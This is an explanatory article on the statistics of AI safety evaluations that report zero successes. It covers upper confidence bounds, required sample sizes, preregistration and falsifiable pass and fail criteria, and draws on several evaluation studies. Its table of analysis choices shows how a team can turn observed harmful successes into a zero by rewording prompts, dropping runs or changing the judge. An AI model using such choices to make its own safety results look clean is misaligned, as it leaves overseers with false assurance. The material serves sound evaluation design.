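# Preregistration, falsifiable predictions and sample size in AI safety evaluations: how to test a claim of zero successes

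## What a count of zero can mean in an AI evaluation

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system produces harmful or forbidden behaviour, usually before the developer releases it. Testers give a model a set of prompts, or have an agent (a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps) attempt the same task repeatedly, and count how often the behaviour appears. Often the count is zero, and the developer can report that the test found no harmful answers, completed attacks or forbidden actions. Regulators have begun to treat safety evaluations as their main empirical basis for oversight, according to Kaur (2026) in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

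Zero successes in 10 attempts and zero in 3,000 support very different claims, although they look the same in a report. The strength of the evidence depends on the number of attempts and the developer's exact claim, and it is weaker if the developer chose either after seeing the results.

### What the evaluation counts

Most of the terms used here come from Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, a trial is one attempt at a task, and a grader is the logic that scores the attempt. One trial may be one answered prompt or one finished agent run. The statistics below also require that each trial end in either success or failure, and that its result not depend on the results of other trials.

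A success means that the model showed the behavior being tested, even if that behavior is undesirable. For example, a success in a test of bug fixing is a repaired program. If the test is whether an agent will carry out a cyberattack, a success is a completed attack, so the developer hopes for zero successes.

Those hopes affect how closely people check a zero. With the strongest current models, Anthropic reads a 0% pass rate over many trials as most often a sign of a broken task, not an incapable agent. Its guide gives an example from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of programming tasks. A task asks for a script without naming a file path, but the grader looks for it at one particular path, so an agent can do the work correctly and still fail. Engineers who hoped for a success will look for that fault, but a safety team that hoped for a zero has less reason to.

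### The observed share and the true rate

Suppose a model succeeds in 4 of 328 trials, an observed rate of 1.2%. The true rate, p, is the share of trials that would succeed in the long run under the same conditions, and it can't be observed directly. If the testers ran another 328 trials, they might count 2 successes, or 7, even if p stayed the same.

An evaluation is an experiment that gives a noisy estimate of an underlying quantity (*evalci*, 2026). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) noted that question-and-answer evaluations were still mostly reported without any statement of uncertainty, and *evalci*, which describes a software library for analysing evaluation scores, makes the same complaint two years later. Researchers are probably most likely to overlook the uncertainty when the score is zero, because 0% looks like a finished measurement.

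The words "under the same conditions" matter because, as Kaur points out, a harm rate depends on more than the model. It also depends on how the testers try to draw out the behaviour, the scoring rule, the kind of attacker they have in mind and how they sample the trials. For example, a stricter grader that counts borderline answers as harmful will raise p even though the model hasn't changed.

The choice of questions also affects what a score can show. *New Report*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's summary of Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues' *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the test contains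 only some of those questions. A safety claim is nearly always about the wider population, because a released model will receive prompts that were not in the test.

### Three claims behind "0 of n"

A developer who reports 0 successes in n trials may mean that the model cannot succeed, that it succeeds less often than some stated rate, or only that the testers saw no successes.

The claim that nobody observed a success is true but adds little information, because it only restates the data. It would be just as true after one trial as after a thousand. It becomes a problem when a reader mistakes it for one of the stronger claims.

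A count of zero cannot establish that the model is incapable. A model that succeeds once in a million trials will show zero in almost any test of practical size, and so will a model that never succeeds. Kaur argues that when the behaviour is rare, a zero is almost as probable from a capable model as from an incapable one, so it is weak evidence of incapability, whereas a single reproduced success is strong evidence of capability. The result also depends on how well the testers elicit the behaviour. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software vulnerabilities. When another team gave the same model better scaffolding (the tools and instructions around it), it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. More trials under the original set-up would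 have measured the 5% more precisely without showing that the model could reach 71%.

Barnett and Thiergart allow one exception. Where the worry is misuse by people, evaluators need to consider only what people can get out of the model, so a team that reliably gets more out of it than attackers can could in principle vouch for it. They doubt that current evaluations meet this standard. The argument would also rest on the team's skill rather than on the size of n.

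A count of zero can support the claim that the true rate is below a stated rate. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for automated AI evaluation, has a small example. The study ran its detector on 20 components in a control condition with nothing to find, and the detector flagged none. From 0 of 20, the paper derives an upper limit of 13.9% on the rate of false alarms. This is below the 20% tolerance that the plan had set beforehand, so the claim that the rate is within tolerance passes. The paper adds that this does not mean the detector never raises false alarms, and that the result offers no guarantee for kinds of component outside the test.

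### The chance of seeing nothing

How much a count of zero reveals about p depends on how often a model with a given p would produce it. The standard way to calculate this is the binomial model, which assumes a fixed number of trials n, two possible results per trial, the same success probability p each time, and independence between trials. Under those assumptions, the chance of exactly k successes is C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n trials succeed.

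For k = 0 this becomes very simple, because there is only one way to have no successes: every trial fails. One trial fails with probability 1 − p. Two trials both fail with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). All n fail with probability

(1 − p)^n

Take 10 runs. A model with a true rate of 10% gives 0.9^10, or about 0.35, so it shows zero successes in roughly one ten-run test out of three. A model with a true rate of 30% gives 0.7^10, or about 0.03. Ten clean runs are thus fair evidence against a rate of 30% and poor evidence against a rate of 10%. The same calculation for other cases gives:

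| True rate | Chance of zero in 10 trials | in 100 trials | in 250 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 34.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 59.9% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 8.1% |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 77.9% |

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) used a random schedule to trigger tool failures at set rates and see how a model reacted to them. At the three rarest rates, the first analysis found no failures in 90 cells of the data. The study had run too few trials for such rare failures to turn up, and zero was close to the most likely outcome given the design. Anyone looking only at the overall curve might have concluded instead that the model's behaviour had changed. The paper calls this the "Empty-Tail Artifact" and recommends routinely checking for it.

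The binomial assumptions never hold perfectly. Tasks differ in difficulty, so the success rate p varies between trials. If the trials are independent, this variation doesn't weaken a zero-success claim about their average rate, because it makes a zero less likely than the binomial formula, (1 − p)^n, implies. For example, five runs at 20% and five at 0% produce no successes 33% of the time, compared with 35% for ten runs at 10%. Dependence between trials is a more serious problem. When many prompts are paraphrases of one another, a model that refuses one tends to refuse them all, which makes a zero more likely than the formula implies.

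### Test, bound, interval and power

The ten clean runs can illustrate four terms that people often confuse. Suppose the developer had claimed beforehand that the true rate was below 30%.

A hypothesis test assumes the opposite of the claim, that the true rate is 30% or more, and calculates how often a result this favourable would then occur. Here it would occur at most 2.8% of the time. If the developer had set a cut-off of 5% in advance, the test would reject the assumption and the claim would pass. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, call a hypothesis of this kind one-sided because it concerns rates on one side of a limit rather than one exact value.

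A 95% upper confidence bound is the success rate at which a result of zero would have exactly a 5% chance. For ten runs, setting (1 − p)^10 equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), which is 25.9%. The test would reject any higher rate. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for assessing whole AI systems, lists the same formula with the reminder that "a bound is not a measurement". The model's true rate might be 20% or 0.001%, and ten runs without a success are too few to distinguish between them.

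For 4 successes in 328 trials, Kaur gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. When there are no successes, the lower end is 0, so only the upper end is informative. Its value varies somewhat between methods, which include the Wilson interval.

Power, which is calculated when planning a study, is the chance that the study will reach the right positive conclusion if a stated true rate holds. A model with a true success rate of 5% should pass a test of whether its rate is below 30%. It has a 60% chance of producing no successes in ten runs, so a test that requires zero successes has 60% power at that rate and wrongly fails the model the other 40% of the time. In the AI literature, "power" more often refers to detecting a difference between two models, which is harder. Kaur calculates that AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, has only 22.6% power to detect a halving of a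 1% harm rate. A run with no harmful responses to the same 520 prompts would still put an upper bound of 0.57% on one model's rate.

The 95% in a 95% upper bound describes how reliable the procedure is over many studies. If someone computes such bounds in study after study, and the assumptions hold, the bound will fall below the true rate in at most 5% of them. A 95% upper bound of 26% does not mean that there is a 95% probability that this model's true rate lies below 26%. As Greenland and colleagues stress, any single interval either contains the true value or does not.

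As an extreme case, suppose a laboratory tests a thousand models, ten runs each, and every one of them has a true success rate of 30%. About 28 models will show no success, and each of those will get an upper bound of 26%, which is wrong. The other 972 or so will get bounds above 30%, which are right. Overall, less than 3% of the bounds are wrong, as intended, but they include the bound for every model that looked safe. To state a probability about a particular model, the laboratory would have to assume how common different true rates were before the test. Statisticians call that assumption a prior distribution, and an interval built with one is a Bayesian interval.

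Training in statistics offers limited protection against misreading statistical results. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how students and professionals interpret them. In one study, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a 95% interval. About 2% recognised all six as false, and experience made no meaningful difference. Other researchers have criticised that questionnaire, so the 2% may exaggerate the problem. But American studies of medical residents and nursing teachers, which used different questions, found correct answers only 12% to 46% of the time.

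### The running example: fewer than 1 run in 100

Suppose a developer wants to claim that its agent completes a specified harmful task in fewer than 1 run in 100. The rate named in the claim, here 1%, is the threshold rate, p0. Ten clean runs are almost no evidence for this claim, because an agent with a true rate of exactly 1% would produce them 90% of the time. The same agent would produce a hundred clean runs 37% of the time. Solving the formula for n gives 299 as the number of clean runs needed to bring that chance below 5%, and Kaur and *R-BED* both give the same number.

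The number of trials is only one of the choices, and it depends on several that come before it. The designer of this evaluation has to decide, roughly in this order:

1. What the claim is: which harmful task, which version of the agent, with what tools and time limit, and below what rate.
2. What counts as a success, and how the grader will recognise it. An agent may announce that it has finished when it has not. Anthropic uses the example of a flight-booking agent, where the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database, whatever the agent told the customer.
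3. What counts as one trial, and where the trials come from, so that each adds information of its own.
4. How to show that the test would catch a success if one occurred.
5. How large a risk of a false pass to accept (a passing result from an agent whose true rate is 1% or more), how many successes would sink the claim, and how many trials that requires.
6. Which method will turn the count into a bound.
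7. When to stop, and what to do with runs that crash or need repeating.

Before the first run, the designer puts all of this in a dated record that nobody can alter, a step known as preregistration. Otherwise, a developer could see no successes in 40 runs, calculate an upper bound of 7.2%, and claim that the aim had always been to show a rate below 8%.

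## Why the analysis should be fixed before the results are seen

If the developer's test requires 299 runs without a success, an agent with a true success rate of 1% will pass it about 5% of the time. That figure assumes the team would count the runs the same way whatever happened in them. Suppose one run ends in a success, and an engineer opens its log and finds that the sandbox (the closed computer environment in which the agent works) had reported an error. The team drops the run as faulty. If the team would find some such reason to drop any single success, the agent passes whenever it has at most one success, which has a 20% chance. If the team could find reasons to drop two successes, the chance rises to 42%.

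This can happen without anyone being dishonest. Sandbox errors do occur, and a run in a broken sandbox is a poor test. But the same error may have occurred in a dozen of the runs without a success, whose logs nobody opened because the results gave no reason to.

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, used the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for decisions about collecting or analysing data that researchers can make after seeing results, and that can change the conclusion. For each kind of flexibility they simulated 15,000 experiments, starting from a design with two groups of 20 observations. All the data came from the same distribution, so any difference a test found was a false positive. A single planned test would produce one 5% of the time. Having two outcome measures to choose from raised this to 9.5%, the option of adjusting for gender to 11.7%, and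 the option of dropping one of three experimental conditions to 12.6%. Researchers who allowed themselves all of these, and also added ten observations per group when the first test was not significant, would get a false positive 60.7% of the time.

The same paper reports a real experiment with an impossible result. Undergraduates who had listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were, by their dates of birth, almost a year and a half younger than those who had heard an instrumental piece. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large only 4% of the time. The result depended on adjusting for the age of each participant's father, one of a dozen things the researchers had asked about. Without the adjustment, the figure was 33%. The first version of the report also omitted that the researchers had used a third song and had checked the results after roughly every ten participants.

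Gelman and Loken pointed out in *The garden of forking paths* (2013) that a researcher who runs only one analysis can have the same problem if different data would have led to a different analysis. Suppose a team saw no successes, so it never had to decide what to do about sandbox errors. If it would have dropped a success because of a sandbox error, its chance of a false pass was still 20%, yet its report looks the same as that of a team that would have kept the success. An outsider can tell the two teams apart only if they wrote down their rules beforehand.

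Psychologists usually hope to find an effect, so flexibility in their analysis tends to produce one. When a safety team hopes for zero successes, the same flexibility will tend to reduce the number of successes it counts. A team trying to demonstrate a dangerous capability has the opposite incentive.

### The choices that AI evaluations add

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, lists 31 such choices, from the selection of the model to the reporting of pilot runs. The paper is about behavioural experiments, in which language models play economic games or answer psychologists' questions, but most of the list applies to safety evaluations too. Here is how nine common choices could change a count of successes:

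| Choice | How it can turn a few successes into zero | How it can turn zero into a few |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Test several versions and report the one with no successes | Switch to a version with weaker refusal training |
| Prompt wording | Keep the wording that the agent refuses | Reword the request until the agent complies |
| Temperature (how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words) | Set it to zero, so that the model nearly always gives its likeliest answer | Raise it, so that unlikely answers come through |
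| Retries | Rerun attempts that crashed, including any that did the harm first | Allow several attempts and count any success |
| Token budget (a cap on how much text the model may produce) | Cut the agent off before it can finish | Give it time to finish |
| Parsing (how a program picks the answer out of the model's text) | Miss a success that comes in an unexpected form | Match a stray word or letter |
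| Refusals | Score an answer that opens with a refusal as a refusal, even if the agent then complies | Ask again after each refusal and score the last answer |
| Judge model | Use a judge that requires a complete, working result | Use one that accepts partial help |
| Dropped runs | Exclude the runs with successes as faulty | Put back runs that the team had excluded |

Most of these are ordinary engineering decisions, and several have no obviously correct setting, but their effects can be large compared with a threshold of 1%. For example, an agent that succeeds in 1% of single attempts will succeed at least once in 4.9% of trials if each trial allows five independent attempts.

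Even with zero successes, the result can depend on whether refusals count as trials. Suppose the agent refuses 250 of 400 requests and tries but fails at the other 150. If all 400 requests count, the 95% upper bound is 0.75%, which is below the developer's threshold. If only the 150 attempts count, the bound is 2.0%, which is above it. Both calculations are correct, but the first is about how often a request ends in harm and the second is about how often a real attempt does. The developer therefore has to say in advance which rate the claim is about.

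Choosing which configuration to report has a similar effect. Suppose a developer tests an agent with ten prompts, running each 299 times, and the true success rate is 1% under every prompt. If the runs are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one prompt will show no successes. A report that describes only that prompt will look like a proper test with a 5% risk of a false pass.

Vaccaro shows the range of possible conclusions in a study of anchoring, the human tendency to let a number seen earlier pull a later estimate toward it. The study combined nine models, three system prompts (standing instructions to the model), three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, which makes 2,430 specifications. Each produced an anchoring index, on which 0 means no effect and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ranged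 from below 0, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher who reported only some of them could conclude that language models anchor as people do, that they don't anchor at all, or that they do the reverse. The researcher could even pick three models from different families that happened to agree and present the agreement as a robustness check.

Some of that spread is probably real. Five of the six things that varied, including the model and the question, change the experiment itself, and models may well differ in how much an anchor shifts their answers. Vaccaro calls the demonstration illustrative and takes no position on whether language models show anchoring. But if a developer tests many configurations, reports one and lets readers assume the result holds for the rest, a real difference between configurations is as much a problem for a safety claim as an accidental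 one.

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large language models as simulated economic agents*, doubted that preregistration offers much when anyone can run an experiment for a dollar in half a minute. Vaccaro draws the opposite conclusion. Experiments on AI agents are cheap and allow many choices, and the configurations that a researcher tried and abandoned do not appear in the published paper. Experiments on people also allow many choices, but recruiting and paying participants makes it expensive to try them all. Standard machine-learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their fixed questions and scoring leave fewer choices.

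The argument about cost applies better to a single chat prompt than to a long agent task, which may take hours and cost much more than a dollar. But rescoring saved transcripts is cheap for almost any evaluation, so a team that can't afford to rerun its agent can still try a second judge, another parsing rule or a different list of exclusions.

### A preregistered study of safety scores

Gringras (2026) tested whether a bare model's safety scores still hold when the model runs inside a scaffold, in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. Before collecting data, Gringras registered the hypotheses, main statistical model and scoring rules on the Open Science Framework, a public archive for dated study plans. The main study scored 60,112 responses from six models, five named in the plan and one added later. The questions tested the models for bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please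 them) and whether they refused the right requests.

The models answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first answer. In map-reduce, the model splits a question into parts, answers them separately and combines the results.

Gringras also registered an equivalence margin, the largest difference that would count as negligible, of 2 percentage points in either direction. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. Their 90% confidence intervals ran from −1.19 to −0.30 and from −1.37 to −0.28, so both counted as equivalent to direct use. Map-reduce lowered the average by 7.3 points and did not count as equivalent. With a margin of 1 point, all three scaffolds would have failed the equivalence test,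 so anyone who chose the margin after seeing the intervals would also have been choosing the conclusion.

The scoring rule was a bigger problem. Gringras had registered another language model as the judge for the refusal questions, but an earlier version of the paper used a keyword classifier, which looks for typical refusal phrases. Across 11,622 responses, agreement between the two methods was only 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

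Gringras compared five exploratory findings under both methods:

- A fall in needless refusals under map-reduce held up, at 15.3 points with keywords and 13.7 with the judge.
- A collapse in agreement of 28.6 points disappeared when the judge scored the answers.
- DeepSeek V3.2 seemed to soften by 14.2 points on borderline questions, but the judge found a change of 3.6 points in the other direction.
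- The rate at which parts of a split-up task leaked information dropped from 39.3% to 4.4%, or from 160 cases in 407 to 18.
- A distinction between three types of safety behaviour survived only in a narrower form.

The keyword classifier would therefore have created, reversed or overstated four of the five findings. None of them was a registered hypothesis, and the main result was much more robust. In the primary check, map-reduce lowered measured safety in all 18 combinations of benchmark, model and rule for handling unreadable answers. One of the six models, Claude Opus 4.6, had also helped to build the evaluation software. Without its scores, the loss under map-reduce was 5.6 points, still far outside the margin.

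A developer who uses a language model instead of keywords to judge responses still has to choose which model to use. In a validation sample, two language-model judges labeled about 5% of the responses differently. That disagreement is too large to determine whether fewer than 1% of responses are harmful, so the developer would need to decide in advance how to resolve disputed cases.

Parsing rules also changed scores. Llama 4 Maverick often reasons at length before it answers, and scoring its last stated answer instead of its first raised its accuracy on one bias test from 76.7% to 93.0%. In a side experiment, a program looking for a single capital letter mistook the pronoun "I" for an answer. Correcting the program reduced the gap between two agent frameworks from 48 points to 15.

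Gringras's registered plan contained an error. The items registered as a test of sycophancy were factual questions about AI, such as whether the model uses self-attention, a standard component of language models. The error came to light only after the items had been used in early data collection. Gringras then added real sycophancy items in an addendum and kept the old ones as a control with no safety content. An addendum made after data collection has begun deserves somewhat less trust than the original plan, but readers can see both the error and the correction. Without a registration, Gringras could have swapped the items and told no one.

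Gringras lists nine differences between the plan and the study, four of which the current version has corrected. One that remains is that the scaffolded runs were mistakenly capped at 1,024 tokens instead of the planned 2,048. The study also excluded 625 empty responses, 519 of which had hit the output cap. In a test that counts completed harmful tasks, a run that stops for lack of tokens looks the same as a safe one unless the team has decided beforehand how to treat it.

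### Evidence from medicine and psychology

Psychologists turned to preregistration after many published findings failed to replicate. Vaccaro recounts that in 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, which repeated published psychology experiments, found statistically significant results in only 36% of its replications, compared with 97% of the original studies. Medicine had started earlier, and the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000.

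Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, compared 55 large heart-disease trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8%). Registration requires researchers to name the main outcome in advance, so they can no longer present whichever outcome improved as the main one.

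The comparison can't show how much of the fall registration caused. Among other changes over the same decades, standard care for heart disease improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and researchers may have moved on to harder questions once the most effective drugs were in use. Because registration became normal for all such trials at about the same time, there is no group of unregistered trials from the later period to compare with.

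Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, avoided the problem of different eras by comparing two kinds of psychology paper. In a Registered Report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish before anyone knows the results. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of 71 Registered Reports and in 96% of 152 ordinary papers. But researchers choose the format, and they may prefer Registered Reports for ideas they doubt or for repeats of earlier studies. Part of the difference must also come from disappointing results that would have gone unpublished without the journal's advance agreement.

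Preregistration without that guarantee has a weaker record. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2024) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples and more often included power calculations, but they did not have a lower share of positive results or smaller effects. Vaccaro cites this paper as early evidence that reforms are working, a stronger claim than its main comparisons support.

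The case for fixing the analysis therefore rests mainly on the fact that flexible analysis produces false results. Simmons and colleagues demonstrated this with simulations, which don't depend on comparing different eras or authors. It is less certain how far registration prevents the problem in practice. Simmons and colleagues wanted researchers to set a rule for ending data collection before they began, and to disclose every measure, condition and exclusion in the paper, but they did not propose registration.

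### Objections to preregistration

Some psychologists think preregistration addresses the wrong problem. Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues (2020), in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, argue that it does not improve a poor theory or a test that has little to do with the theory, so a study can follow its registered plan exactly and still be bad.

The objection is correct about test quality. Gringras registered the wrong items for sycophancy, and registration did not prevent the mistake. The study also produced a misleading zero in its side experiment on agent frameworks. No model ever chose "unknown", the answer a model gives when it declines to guess from a stereotype, because the software had left the answer options out of the prompt. This made it look as though the frameworks had made the models more biased. Gringras found the fault by reading the prompts and responses, and a plan fixed in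 advance would not have revealed it.

A developer who claims a rate below 1% is making a claim about a frequency under stated conditions, not testing a theory of how the agent works. The 5% risk of a false pass depends on the whole procedure, including what the team would have done if they had seen a success. Fixing the procedure in advance is therefore necessary for such a claim, though it isn't enough to make the test a good one.

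Plans can also be vague, or researchers can ignore them. A plan to "exclude invalid runs" leaves open almost everything that mattered in the sandbox example. Gringras registered a second experiment with fresh questions, but the study reused 600 questions from the main dataset and never ran the registered tests. Gringras therefore presents the results as descriptive only, which is the proper way to handle such a departure, but it depended on the author admitting it.

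*High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2023) reported that 16 new findings replicated well when laboratories used rigorous methods, including preregistration. It also stated that its own analyses were preregistered, which two critics, Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer, challenged. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the article in 2024, citing among other reasons the lack of preregistration for the measures and analyses behind its main claim. The authors agreed that their statements about preregistration were wrong but disputed the journal's other concerns. The statements had passed peer review, and only a comparison with the dated records showed that they were false. A developer's claim to have preregistered an evaluation deserves little trust if nobody outside the company can make the same comparison.

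A team can still weaken preregistration by exploring first and registering afterwards. For example, it might try twenty prompts in private, find one that the agent always refuses, and then register a test of 299 runs with that prompt. The new runs are a fair test of that prompt, but they provide very little evidence about the other nineteen. Vaccaro would require researchers to disclose their pilot testing, including how many prompts and models they tried. A dishonest team could still lie, but a false written statement is riskier than an omission.

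The worry that preregistration discourages exploration seems weaker. Researchers can still explore freely if they label the results as exploratory, and Gringras's study benefited from doing so. The registered analysis showed that map-reduce lowered safety scores, but not why. Later exploration showed that the scaffold usually passed on the parts of a multiple-choice question without the answer options. When Gringras restored the options on 200 questions, four of five models recovered 40% to 91% of their losses, while the fifth, Llama 4, recovered none. For a safety team, the natural order is to search freely for prompts that produce the harmful behaviour, then register a test of those prompts on new runs.

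Vaccaro argues that publishing code makes only the final version of an experiment reproducible. Machine-learning researchers sometimes prefer this to preregistration because anyone can then rerun the experiment. But someone who runs the developer's code may well get zero successes again without learning that the same agent succeeded under three other prompts.

Finally, a plan can allow for changes to the model, which are frequent and may make the plan seem out of date before the test begins. If a developer replaces the agent halfway through, the runs come from two different agents, which is a problem with or without a plan. A plan can include a rule for this case, such as restarting the count. Sometimes the model changes without the tester deciding to change it. Gringras found that 2,000 responses attributed to Gemini 3 Pro had come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and excluded them because they did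 not match the protocol.

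## Turning a safety claim into a prediction that can fail

Registering a plan does little good if no result could contradict the claim in it. "Our agent does not carry out cyberattacks" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify what would count against it. If the agent broke into a test network, the developer could sincerely reply that the network was unrealistic, that a person had helped, or that one break-in in a thousand attempts hardly matters.

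To make the claim testable, the developer has to fix six things. Suppose that the harmful task in the running example is to copy a customer database out of a simulated company network:

| What the plan fixes | In the running example |
|---|---|
| The behaviour | Copying the customer database to a server outside the network |
| The conditions and the effort allowed | One named version of the agent, with a command line and a web browser, two hours and one attempt per run, no human help |
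| The scoring rule | A run is a success if the server's log shows that the whole database arrived, whatever the agent reports |
| The threshold rate | 1% of runs |
| The tolerated chance of a false pass | 5% |
| The result that refutes the claim | 7 or more successes in 299 runs |

The last row gives the falsification target, the result that the developer agrees in advance would show the claim to be wrong.

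The new claim is much narrower than the old one, so the developer also has to explain why results on the database task are evidence about cyberattacks in general. *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, sets out one way to do this. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a given context, and this template is for systems that are supposedly too weak to do serious harm. The writer of the safety case divides cyber risk into risk models, each with an attacker, a means of harm and a target. In one, the AI helps a non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. For each risk model, the writer chooses security exercises as proxy tasks, and then evaluations that measure performance on them.

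The template focuses on the easiest risky actions, because a system that can't manage those is very unlikely to manage harder ones. Zero successes on a hard task are easier to get and are weaker evidence of safety. If the database is unusually well protected, for example, an agent could fail all 299 runs and still be able to steal from most real companies.

### "Cannot" and "rarely"

If the developer claims that the agent cannot copy the database, one valid success refutes the claim, no matter how many other attempts fail. But the test procedure may report a success from an incapable model, with a probability that Kaur calls ε. A reproduced success is about 1/ε times as likely from a capable model as from an incapable one, so if ε is 1%, it multiplies the odds that the model is capable by about 100.

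If the developer claims only that the agent copies the database in at most 1% of runs, one success is weak evidence against the claim. An agent with a true rate of 0.3% would succeed at least once in 299 runs 59% of the time. The count refutes the claim only if it is higher than an agent at the 1% threshold would plausibly produce. Such an agent averages about three successes in 299 runs. It reaches six or more 8.2% of the time and seven or more 3.2% of the time, so seven is the lowest target that keeps the risk of rejecting a true claim below 5%.

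*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) applies both standards. When an AI research agent reaches a good result after a series of experiments, the paper's audit protocol checks whether the agent needed those experiments. Fresh agents using the same model try to reach the same score with the same starting information, tools and budget, but no new measurements. A success is a fresh agent that reaches the score, so zero successes would support the claim that the experiments were needed. Four audits each recorded 0 successes in 96 attempts. In another case, a mathematical packing problem, a single attempt produced two different solutions that reached the required score, and the verdict was "refuted".

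To pass, an audit needs zero successes and an upper bound of at most 5% on the success rate. Ning and colleagues allowed a 1% chance of error instead of the usual 5%, so for 0 successes out of 96 their one-sided 99% upper bound is 1 − 0.01^(1/96), or 4.68%. At 95% confidence, the bound would be 3.1%.

Requiring zero successes is stricter than requiring a low success rate. If the true rate were 1%, far below the 5% limit, 96 attempts would still produce at least one success 62% of the time and so refute the claim. That strictness is reasonable for Ning and colleagues, who want to know whether any other route to the result exists. A developer who claims only that something is rare should not treat a single success as a refutation.

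### A pass should be hard to get

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific claim must rule out some possible observation, and that scientists should look for that observation. Claims about rates are hard to test this way, because even an agent with a true success rate of 0.1% could succeed in all 299 runs. Popper argued that researchers therefore have to agree to treat sufficiently improbable results as refutations. The 5% limits in the running example are an agreement of this kind.

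A claim can meet Popper's condition and still face a weak test. Suppose the developer tests "fewer than 1 run in 100" with only ten runs. Two successes would refute the claim, since an agent with a 1% success rate produces two or more in ten runs only 0.4% of the time. But two successes would also be rare if the true rate were slightly above 1%, so the test would probably fail to show that the claim was false.

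The philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of severe testing, as summarised in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026), is that a claim gains credibility by passing a test that would probably have detected a flaw if there were one. *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances* (2023) gives the negative version, that agreement between data and a claim is poor evidence for the claim if the method had little ability to detect a flaw.

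When a pass requires zero successes, the severity of the test is easy to calculate. It is the chance that a model exactly at the threshold rate p0 would have shown at least one success, 1 − (1 − p0)^n:

| Result | Claim about the true rate | Chance that a model at the threshold would have failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 runs | Below 1% | 9.6% |
| 0 of 299 runs | Below 1% | 95.0% |
| 0 of 20 components | Below 20% | 98.8% |
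| 0 of 96 attempts | Below 5% | 99.3% |

The ten-run test is by far the weakest of the four. All the figures are correct only if the test would record a success when one happened, and the developer has to show separately that it would.

The 0 of 20 comes from *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, in which the detector raised no false alarms, giving an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. Twenty trials were enough because the preset tolerance of 20% was loose. The study describes this tolerance as specific to the one experiment and, alongside the permitted conclusion, rules out concluding that the false-alarm rate is below 5%. Counting each component separately under each of three demand conditions gives a more flattering result, 0 of 54 with an upper limit of 5.4%. The study reports the 5.4% only as a description because the plan had named the component as the unit.

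### Supported, refuted or undecided

With 299 runs, zero successes support the developer's claim and seven or more refute it. A count from one to six does neither, and the plan needs a third verdict, undecided, for those cases. The verdict an agent gets depends on its true rate as follows:

| True rate | Supported (0 successes) | Undecided (1 to 6) | Refuted (7 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74.1% | 25.9% | under 0.1% |
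| 0.5% | 22.3% | 77.6% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 5.0% | 91.8% | 3.2% |
| 3% | under 0.1% | 20.5% | 79.5% |

Without the middle verdict, the developer would have to treat those counts as either a pass or a refutation. If up to six successes counted as a pass, an agent with a true rate of exactly 1% would pass 97% of the time. If a single success counted as a refutation, the developer would wrongly refute the claim for 78% of agents with a true rate of 0.5%. More runs make undecided verdicts less common but can't eliminate them, because some agents will always have a true rate close to the threshold.

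If the result is undecided, the developer has not shown that the rate is below 1%, so it cannot use that claim to justify a release. The plan should specify what happens next, such as a larger test with fresh runs.

A test can also be inconclusive because something went wrong with it. Ning and colleagues attribute every inconclusive verdict to either statistical uncertainty or an incomplete audit. After the 96 attempts, they compared agents that received real experimental results with agents that received none. On a set of radar data, 16 of 30 agents with results reached the target score, compared with 0 of 30 without them. The verdict was inconclusive because the plan required the lower confidence limit of the difference to be at least 30 percentage points, and it was 9. A separate check on the comparison also fell outside its permitted range. On a set of yacht measurements, 9 of 30 agents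 with results and 0 of 30 without them reached the target, but the audit was incomplete because a file that should have stayed fixed had changed during one of the checks.

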